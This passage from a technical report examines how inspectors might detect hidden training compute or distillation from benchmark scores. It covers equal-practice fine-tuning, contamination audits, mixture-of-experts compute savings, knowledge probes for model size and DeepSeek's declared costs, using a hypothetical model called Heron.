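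| Test | Gap between newer and older models, usual format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, since memorising the questions should have given them a lead in the usual format too. The researchers also ran the reverse test on MMLU, and when they removed the lettered options, the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

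The result held with the dividing date moved two months in either direction, with the fine-tuning settings adjusted to favour newer models, and for 36 chat models. The main sample includes no Phi models, so the study doesn't show how much of Phi's advantage equal practice would remove.

The study also suggests that test preparation accounts for much of the apparent drift. Among the best models at each level of compute, the improvement since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size once the models had equal practice.

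### Equal practice as a correction

An inspector could apply the same procedure to a compute declaration. They would fine-tune the suspicious model and all the reference models on the same practice questions until the scores stopped rising, then fit the baseline to the new scores and calculate the residual from it.

Suppose practice raises the baseline at Heron's declared compute from 50 to 58, and the slope stays at 10 points. If Heron had already practised heavily, its score might rise only from 60 to 61. The residual would then fall to 3 points and the compute factor to 2. If Heron had practised no more than the other models and its high score came from hidden compute, the score might rise to 68, and the compute factor would still be 10.

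Practice could also make compute estimates more precise. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. With compute equally spread in both cases, this cuts the scatter around the line, measured in orders of magnitude of compute, to about a third. A similar reduction in the MIT data would shrink one standard deviation from a factor of 4.3 to about 1.6, and a compute factor of 5 would be more than three standard deviations from normal. That is probably too optimistic, because many of the older models scored near chance before practice, and compute explains very little in that range.

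Fine-tuning takes little compute. Doing it for all the models took about 10,000 H100 hours, or $20,000 at $2 an hour, and testing them took another 400 hours. Three passes through the 200 million tokens of mathematics practice would take Heron 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of its declared compute.

Access and suitable data are harder to get. The inspector needs the model's weights, or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning under supervision. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt warn in the first version of their paper (2024) that practice data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks, and that the method can't easily correct for a developer's private practice data. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, also got worse when fine-tuned at the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and needed a lower one. An inspector who missed this would understate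 a suspicious model's residual.

The correction can also hide distillation. OpenAI's models wrote much of the mathematics practice data, so every model fine-tuned on it for the comparison gets some help from a teacher. A model that had already learned the same skills from a teacher would lose its advantage. Fine-tuning all the models on the same data also doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on leaked test questions, so leaks need a separate check.

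### How well contamination audits work

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three ways of detecting whether a model had trained on a particular dataset. They used 25 models, many with public training data, so they could check the results. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Tests whether the model finds the suspected text more familiar than similar text it has never seen | Mistakes differences between the two texts for evidence of training |
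| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Makes the same comparison with synthetic text | Benchmarks contain too little text to produce a realistic imitation |
| CoDeC | Tests whether showing the model other examples from the dataset fails to help it, as expected if it already knows them | Gives similar results for the parts of a dataset the model trained on and the parts it didn't |

LLM Dataset Inference did best under controlled conditions, with 28 of 32 results correct. On OLMo 2, it wrongly reported training on two benchmarks that the developers had not used. It also missed every case of training on one set of medical exam questions. A false alarm could lead an inspector to blame contamination for a score that came from hidden compute.

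Another approach needs only the model's answers. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) rewords each public question in two ways, keeping the numbers and the answer the same, and checks whether the model does better on the original wording. Its audit of five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC found no sign of an advantage from earlier exposure.

They also trained four models on 100 of the questions to measure how much such an audit can miss. Scores rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on new wordings. An audit that compares the two would detect only the 6-point difference, so they estimate that it misses about 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. Their rule for declaring contamination is even more cautious, and it detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11% of simulated audits.

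In the table of explanations for Heron's score, contamination added 10 points. If Heron behaved like those four models, an audit of this kind would show a difference of about 2.4 points, too small to detect reliably with 200 questions. Entirely new problems, like those in GSM1k, would reveal more, because memorised answers don't help with them. But a drop on new problems can also come from training on problems in the old benchmark's style.

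In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model delete, rewrite and add noise to parts of a question, then asked another copy to answer from the combined results. Some models did better this way than with the full question, which the researchers attribute to memorization of the benchmark. The evidence is thin because they used only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for a score near 50%, and because the copies might have raised scores by partly solving the problem as they rewrote it.

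Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical audits can't yet replace open records of the training data. For a model like Phi-4, those records would have to include the source passages and prompts behind the synthetic text. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which reworded test questions got past filters that look for matching words, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on those questions matched far larger models.

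## Mixture-of-experts models

A change of architecture, like curated data or practice, can raise a model's score without adding to its declared compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* describes the design as the consensus approach to building large models efficiently, so inspectors will see it often.

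### How a router chooses experts

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token goes through all of every feed-forward network. In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward network is replaced by many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

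DeepSeek (2024) describes the details in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The model has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A token arrives at the router as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router compares this list with a stored list for each expert, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores into weights that add up to 1. With u for the token's numbers and w for the weights, the output is

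output = u + shared expert(u) + Σ w × chosen expert(u)

Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the 256 experts in each of 58 layers account for about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active total to 37 billion, or 5.5% of the model's parameters.

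Training compute depends on the active parameters because an expert does no computation in the forward or backward pass for tokens the router sends elsewhere. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate 6 × active parameters × tokens with a detailed count of FLOPs. The two were close at every sparsity level they tested, and closer for larger models.

How much information a mixture-of-experts model can store depends on its total parameter count. Different tokens go to different experts, so training adjusts all 671 billion parameters, and all of them can hold information. This is probably why *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do.

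The extra storage is useful only if the router spreads tokens across the experts. Without correction, a router can send nearly all tokens to a few experts and leave the rest almost untrained. DeepSeek prevents this by adding a small bonus or penalty to each expert's score when the router ranks them, and adjusting it after every training step based on how many tokens the expert received. With an even spread, each expert that the router can choose processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion in DeepSeek-V3's training text.

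### DeepSeek-V3 beside Llama 3.1 405B

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training is

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Later stages added less than 5% to the chip-hours. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure. This would put the model at six times the EU threshold instead of a third of it.

DeepSeek reports using 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, though critics question how much of the company's spending its figures cover. That total rules out the larger compute estimate, which counts all the parameters, because each chip would have had to run at about three times its peak speed. Counting all the parameters, as the MIT data appear to do, would make a real compute factor of 18 look like 1.

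Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 12 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. DeepSeek tested both models itself and limited the finished versions of both to 8,192 tokens per answer. It measured a GPQA Diamond score of 51.1% for Llama, which agrees with Epoch AI's measurement.

The last column of the table assumes a dense baseline that passes exactly through Llama 3.1 405B. The factor is 12 if DeepSeek-V3 has the same score as Llama, and a higher score multiplies that factor further. The column uses the earlier slopes of 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute for MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, and 12 points per tenfold increase for GPQA Diamond.

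| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3's compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, finished models | 86.0% | 86.1% | 12 |
| MMLU-Pro, finished models | 73.3% | 75.9% | 18 |
| GPQA Diamond, finished models | 51.1% | 59.1% | 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, after pre-training only | 52.8% | 64.4% | 53 |

With a limit of 5, an inspector would flag DeepSeek-V3 on every row. But the size of the anomaly depends a lot on the reference model. Qwen 2.5 72B is also dense, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and scored 71.6% on MMLU-Pro and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond in the same tests. A baseline through Qwen gives DeepSeek-V3 a factor of about 5 on MMLU-Pro and 17 on GPQA Diamond.

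Part of the anomaly comes from training data rather than the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code in the pre-training text and distilled reasoning skills from its R1 models during the later stages of training. Training an older model on the R1 data raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% but doubled the length of its answers.

Loss on general text is less sensitive to these choices. On the Pile, a broad collection of documents, Llama 3.1 405B had a loss of 0.542 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.548. DeepSeek-V3 used a twelfth of the compute and was slightly worse at predicting text, which implies a compute factor of a little under 12.

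### How much compute sparsity saves

Llama and DeepSeek-V3 differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design. Controlled studies train dense and sparse models on the same data, though at a much smaller scale.

Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained models with between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP each and varied sparsity, the share of experts that a token doesn't use, from 0 to 98%. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss if their total size could grow. The benefit was about as large at the highest budget as at the lowest. They report the improvement in loss but not the compute saved. When they held total size fixed, too much sparsity made models worse, and a dense design was usually best for models with up to about 500 million parameters.

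*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fits one formula to more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 1 to 32 experts. It finds that the compute saving grows with both model size and the number of experts. The paper explains its chart with the example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a factor of 1.7.

These results conflict with an influential 2022 study, in which Clark and colleagues concluded that the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow. Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, regardless of size. According to Abnar and colleagues, later researchers traced the conclusion partly to this design flaw.

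The most direct estimates come from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They work on the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, and they trained more than 300 models with 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The share of experts in use ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. They define

saving = compute a dense model needs ÷ compute the sparse model needs, for the same loss

Loss fell steadily as the share of experts in use fell. Making the experts smaller and more numerous also helped, up to a point. For experts of DeepSeek-V3's relative size, their fitted formula comes to roughly

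saving = (A + 0.016)^(−k), with k = 0.076 × log₁₀(C) − 1.03

where A is the share of experts that each token uses. Because k rises with compute, so does the saving.

| Training compute | Half the experts in use | One in ten | One in 29, as in DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 | 6.5 | 13 |

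Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. Tian and colleagues also tested the formula beyond that range with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them per token. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute, as the formula had predicted. Its training run used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

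At DeepSeek-V3's compute, the formula gives a 12-fold compute saving, almost exactly what the comparison of losses on the Pile suggests. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because DeepSeek-V3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest training run used to derive the formula, and its data and other methods differed from Llama's.

It is still unclear whether the saving keeps growing. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* confirmed at five budgets that sparsity lowers the achievable loss, but a constant saving would also produce that result. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines in theory when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. In that case, sparsity would save the same factor at every scale, as in Gundlach and colleagues' example of a fixed twofold advantage.

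The saving in loss also doesn't carry over equally to every test. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same loss did equally well on most tasks, but the sparse ones did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect the cause is that sparse models use fewer parameters per token. The pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 was similarly weak on RACE-High, a set of English reading exams, scoring 51.3% to Llama's 56.8%. But it did better than Llama on DROP, another reading test, so the pattern isn't consistent.

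### What released weights show about compute

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can count the experts in each layer, see how many the router picks, and work out the total and active parameters exactly. To calculate pre-training compute, an inspector then needs only the number of training tokens, which the weights don't contain.

A model's size is a poor guide to how many tokens it was trained on. For a training budget of 10^22 FLOP, the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives an optimum of about 5 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 11 per active parameter for a model with 32 experts, whereas DeepSeek used 400 per active parameter.

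The active parameter count does show what a false declaration would require. If Heron uses all 50 billion of its parameters for each token, pre-training it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the declared 3 × 10^24 would have taken 100 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek used. This is possible because a developer can repeat its data, but it is a much more specific claim than "hidden compute", and an inspector can ask for the data records. This reasoning doesn't limit how much compute could be hidden in reinforcement learning.

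Weights also show only the model's final form. Some developers convert a trained dense model into a mixture of experts, a practice known as upcycling. A compute estimate then needs one parameter count for the tokens before the conversion and another for those after it, and the released file may not record when the conversion happened.

Outsiders can't see a closed model's total or active parameter count. Suppose Heron's 50 billion parameters were only the active ones, and the model used about one in 22 of its experts for each token. Its declared compute would be unchanged, but by Tian and colleagues' formula, sparsity alone would account for its whole compute factor of 10 relative to a dense baseline.

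### Sparsity as a variable in the baseline

The regression by Mertens and colleagues has no term for sparsity, so any effect of experts ends up in the developer effects or in the remainder for each model. Adding it takes two terms. With x = log₁₀(1 ÷ A), which is zero for a dense model,

log-odds = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + s × x + t × x × log₁₀(C)

The coefficient s measures the benefit of sparsity, and t measures how that benefit changes with compute. Leaving out t would cause the same kind of error as applying a single drift correction at all scales. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives a 4.3-fold saving for DeepSeek-V3's design. Dividing the real model's factor of 12 by 4.3 would leave an unexplained factor of almost 3.

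An inspector with too few reference models to fit these terms could take the compute saving from controlled studies and use it to convert each sparse model's compute to its dense equivalent. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes about 3.9 × 10^25, close to Llama's figure. Its compute factors on the baseline through Llama fall from 12 to 1 on IFEval, from 18 to 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, and from 54 to 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. The inspector would no longer flag it on any of these benchmarks, though GPQA Diamond is close to the threshold. If the true saving were only 6.7, the value the formula gives at 10^22 FLOP, the GPQA Diamond factor would be 8 and the inspector would still flag the model.

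The inspector also has to measure sparsity the same way as the study behind the correction. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5% of its experts but 5.5% of its parameters for each token. Using 5.5% instead of 3.5% in Tian and colleagues' formula lowers the saving from 12 to 9.

The correction for sparsity also overlaps with the correction for drift. DeepSeek-V2 used 8.9% of its parameters per token, and its successor used 5.5%. If other developers have also made their models sparser, that change accounts for part of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. An inspector who divides a compute factor by the expected drift and then by the saving from sparsity would count that part twice, and could clear a developer that had hidden compute. An inspector who compares a sparse model with recent models of similar sparsity needs neither correction, if enough of those models have reliable compute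 figures.

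## Factual knowledge compared with reasoning skill

Correcting a score for drift, practice or sparsity requires reference models that an inspector may not have. Another approach compares a model's recall of obscure facts with its reasoning skill. This could distinguish distillation from hidden compute if distilled models reason well but recall few such facts, while models with large hidden training runs do well at both.

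### The argument in four steps

1. A model has to store an obscure fact, because it can't work the fact out from anything else it knows.
2. Each parameter holds only a few bits of information, so a model that knows a great many obscure facts must be large.
3. A teacher can pass on its reasoning cheaply, but not its broad knowledge.
4. Strong reasoning with thin knowledge therefore suggests distillation, and strength in both suggests scale.

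*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study by Bojie Li of Pine AI, illustrates the first step with Hackergame, a hacking contest that began at a Chinese university in 2014. A model might guess that the contest began between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year from about 500 still takes about 9 bits of information (2^9 = 512), which reasoning can't supply. A method for solving equations, by contrast, works on every equation of the same kind.

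For the second step, the study cites two estimates of how much a model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li put it at about 2 bits per parameter, and John Morris and colleagues at about 3.6. Heron's 50 billion parameters could therefore hold 100 to 180 billion bits, or roughly 13 to 23 gigabytes.

An inspector can't apply that limit directly to a test. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,400 nine-bit facts (12,600 bits) would fit into about 6,300 parameters. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* reports an estimate that, at the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Models of that size know far less, probably because most facts appear too rarely in their training data for them to learn. An inspector therefore needs measurements of real models to link knowledge to size.

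### Estimating size from 1,400 questions

Li first published such measurements in April 2026 and has since revised them. He assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. One of the easiest is what the capital of Norway is, and one of the hardest is which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the publication records of computer scientists.

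Li sorted the questions by trying them on six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the fitted line is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and a typical 50-billion-parameter model scores 51%. The fit has an R² of 0.91. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

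These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Li left out about ten open models that refuse unusually many questions or that later training had damaged. On a set of 100 open models, R² is 0.815. Individual estimates can be very wrong. The method gives 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 405B, which has 405 billion, and 4 billion for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion. An inspector cannot tell whether a closed model is another such outlier.

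For mixture-of-experts models alone, R² is 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active parameters, though part of the gap is because active counts vary less among these models.

The most useful result for an inspector is that recall scores at a fixed model size rose by only 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33) across open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If recall had followed the Densing Law, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li made the same comparison for scores that developers had published on other tests.

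| Test | Models | R² with log of parameters | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

GPQA Diamond scores for models of a given size rose by about 24 points a year. A baseline for factual recall would go out of date much more slowly than one for reasoning, at least as a guide to model size.

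### Scoring rules and faulty questions

The first version of the study attracted attention for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside researchers reran the code and found that the figure depended heavily on an arbitrary scoring rule.

That version subtracted a point for every wrong answer. A small model that got 10% of a tier right, got 70% wrong and declined to answer the rest would score −60% for the tier. Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this raised their scores most and made the fitted line flatter. A flatter line gives a much larger estimate for a closed model with a high score.

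The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these asked about a scientist who shares a name with another scientist. When the researchers removed the flagged questions and allowed negative scores, their estimate of GPT-5.5's size fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They warned readers not to treat this figure as reliable either. Allowing negative scores also worsened the fit to open models. Their finding of no drift held in every check.

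Li responded by dropping the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative. He removed 89 faulty questions and now gives ranges for closed models. He also published estimates under other scoring rules.

| Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero? | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the current rule) | Makes no difference | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
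| −0.25 | Yes | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.25 | No | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| −1 | Yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | No | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | No | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

Li sensibly prefers the current rule because it leaves nothing to adjust, although it doesn't fit best. However, the fit to open models can't show which rule is right for closed ones. The two rules with a penalty of 0.25 fit almost equally well, yet their estimates differ by 1.1 trillion parameters. Other changes between the versions roughly halved the original rule's estimate, from 9.7 trillion to 4.9 trillion.

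The published interval for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Even that may be too narrow, because very few of the open models in the fit have a trillion parameters or more.

### Do facts pass from teacher to student?

Li's results also allow a test of the third step, because his 201 models include distilled models and some of their teachers.

| Model | Parameters | Score, all tiers | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Estimated parameters |
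|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 70% | 87% | 68% | 793 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B distilled from R1 | 70 billion | 57% | 66% | 36% | 119 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 57% | 71% | 30% | 113 billion |
| GPT-4o (teacher) | Not published | 65% | 80% | 56% | |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 43% | 26% | 10% | 16 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 50% | 49% | 14% | 40 billion |

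Distillation from R1 left Llama's factual recall almost unchanged. The differences in tiers 4 and 5 go in opposite directions and are small given that each test has at most 200 questions. The same kind of training had raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 50%, so distillation transferred reasoning skill far more readily than obscure facts.

Phi-4 shows the same gap between reasoning skill and factual knowledge. It beat GPT-4o in the science and mathematics tests by Abdin and colleagues, yet it answers 10% of tier 5 questions, while GPT-4o answers 56%. It also matches Qwen 2.5 72B on MMLU-Pro and MATH but recalls fewer obscure facts.

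But Phi-4's knowledge is normal for a model with 14 billion parameters, and thin only in comparison with models that reason equally well. An inspector who saw strong reasoning and a knowledge score of 43% could correctly conclude that the model was small, but couldn't tell whether its reasoning came from a teacher, careful data selection or reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also has about as much knowledge as its size predicts. Estimating its size from its knowledge gives 29 billion parameters, and it has 32 billion.

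These two students learned from text generated by a teacher, but training on the teacher's probabilities might transfer more knowledge. Google trained its Gemma 3 models to match a larger model's probabilities for many possible next tokens. Estimates based on factual knowledge put the versions with 27, 12, 4 and 1 billion parameters at 25, 10, 4 and 0.6 billion. Distillation evidently didn't give them more factual knowledge than ordinary models of their size. But without undistilled versions trained on the same text, we can't tell how many of their facts came from the teacher.

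Teaching facts by distillation can take little compute. Suppose a teacher generates statements of 10 million facts, each 50 tokens long, and Heron trains on every statement 100 times. Training on these 50 billion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 50 billion, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is half a percent of Heron's declared compute. Developers usually use teachers to generate worked solutions instead, probably because those are worth more to customers and because ordinary web text already contains the facts. The third step therefore describes developers' current practice, which a developer could change to disguise distillation.

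Some false facts may already pass from one model to another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares the wrong answers that pairs of models give to questions in tiers 5 and 6. When two models from different companies both answer wrongly, they almost never give the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral or Qwen-Max in 36 to 50% of such cases. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on text from several models. Many of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen questions, and models trained on the same faulty web page could also share an error.

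### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

The second step is about storage, but Li's questions measure recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test the two separately with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they give the model the passage that leads up to a fact and either let it continue or replace the last sentence with a question. The model counts as having stored the fact if more than half of its answers to either prompt are correct. To count as knowing the fact, it has to answer four questions without the passage. Two of these reverse the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

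In a study of 13 models and about 4.5 million answers, the strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% directly and 11 to 12% even after thinking. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed ones. It could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63% of those from the least-viewed ones.

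*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* points out that some of this gap is inevitable because the storage test is lenient and the recall test is strict. This difference in strictness can't easily explain why the gap grows so much for obscure facts.

A knowledge score depends on how much a model thinks before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. In Li's data, thinking raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, equivalent to having 1.4 times as many parameters, but the effect ranged from −11 to +17 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate from its score is 181 billion without thinking and 2.2 trillion with it.

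Testing which facts a model has stored might give better estimates of its size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures didn't decline in the same way. Profiling a frontier model costs about $500. But these facts are too well known to distinguish between the largest models, so an inspector would need more obscure facts and a new baseline.

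### Refusals, search tools and narrow training data

Developers can also lower a model's knowledge score by training it to say "I don't know". Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51%. In tier 5, Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. On the fitted line, the drop in score corresponds to 22 times fewer parameters. Li thinks most of the drop comes from the refusals, but it is uncertain whether Sonnet 4 could have correctly answered the questions it declined.

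The current scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so estimates for cautious models are best treated as lower limits. Penalizing wrong answers helps these models but introduces the arbitrary choices that undermined the first version. An inspector could instead require a best guess or offer multiple-choice options, but the reference models would have to take the same version of the test.

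Search tools cause the opposite error, since a small model that looks up the answers appears to know a lot. Li infers that the models he tested weren't searching, because none got more than about 28% of the hardest tier right. An inspector who has the weights can rule out search by running the model offline, but with a closed model the inspector depends on the developer to switch off any search behind the interface.

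The choice of training text also affects which facts a model knows. For phi-1.5, Microsoft's researchers selected 20,000 topics and had a model generate about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on them. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, the rest of the training data was phi-1's filtered code and other synthetic text. A model can't learn a museum's founding year from text that doesn't include it, however many parameters the model has. A very large model trained this way would have the profile of a small one, and an inspector might wrongly attribute its reasoning to a teacher model.

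A model can appear larger than it is if its training text happens to resemble the test. About 43% of the questions in Li's three hardest tiers concern computer scientists, so training on a lot of computing text could have this effect. For a sample of 78 facts about places and institutions, the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that knew the answer, which suggests that models learn the facts their training text repeats.

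### From parameters to compute

Knowing a model's total parameter count exactly would not reveal its training compute, because the number of active parameters and training tokens could still vary widely. Suppose Heron scores 51%, which is typical of models with 50 billion parameters.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 10 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
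| All | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| All | 10 trillion (declared) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest total is about 180 times the lowest, and all four are compatible with the same score. Uncertainty in the size estimate adds another factor of 3.2 in either direction.

Knowledge scores at a fixed model size have not drifted, which suggests that training on more text has only a weak effect on them. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B on more than 200, and other developers have also moved towards more text. If the extra text had taught these models many obscure facts, these scores should have risen noticeably. This weak effect keeps the knowledge baseline from ageing, but it also makes the baseline a poor detector of hidden training tokens.

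Equal size and compute don't guarantee equal knowledge either. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are both dense, have almost the same number of parameters and used similar compute. Llama's score of 57% leads to a size estimate of 113 billion parameters, and Qwen's score of 50% leads to an estimate of 40 billion. An inspector who relied on those estimates would wrongly conclude that Llama is almost three times as large as Qwen.

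### Four profiles of Heron

Suppose Heron is a closed model and the inspector tests it without search tools. Its reasoning score is either the expected 50 or an anomalous 60. A knowledge score of 51% is typical of a model with Heron's declared 50 billion parameters, while 67% is typical of a model ten times as large.

| | Knowledge score 51% | Knowledge score 67% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning score 50** | The declaration fits both scores | A larger model than declared, perhaps with little reasoning training, or text unusually rich in facts |
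| **Reasoning score 60** | Distillation, reinforcement learning, curated data or practice for the test; or hidden compute spent on more tokens | A larger model with hidden compute; or a sparse model whose 50 billion parameters are only the active ones |

Under the fourth step of the argument, the bottom-left cell would indicate distillation and the bottom-right cell would indicate hidden compute. But a sparse Heron could reach the bottom-right cell even if the developer declared its compute accurately, because its inactive experts store facts without adding to training compute. The inspector could ask the developer for the total parameter count, which would be much larger than 50 billion if Heron were sparse.

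The bottom-left cell is some evidence against one kind of hidden compute. If the developer had used ten times the declared compute and divided the increase equally between parameters and tokens, Heron would have about 158 billion parameters and should score 59% on knowledge. That is 8 points above the observed 51%, at the edge of the 90% prediction interval. If the errors are normally distributed, a score of 51% is about four times as likely for a model of the declared size as for the larger one. That difference in likelihood could easily disappear if Heron is unusually cautious or was trained on a narrow selection of text.

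The developer could also have kept Heron at 50 billion parameters and trained it on 100 trillion tokens. Its knowledge score would probably have stayed close to 51%, and the inspector would have seen the same profile as in a model that had learned from a teacher.

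## DeepSeek and other disputed cases

DeepSeek attracted suspicions of both hidden compute and distillation. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. DeepSeek had said that training V3 cost less than $6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of distillation.

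V3 drew doubts because it seemed too good for its declared cost, which is an informal version of a residual. But the later evidence came mostly from chips, customer accounts and documents, and very little came from benchmark scores.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek lists 2.664 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the later stages. These total 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that US rules allowed Chinese companies to buy until October 2023. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million, so that figure isn't a record of what the company spent.

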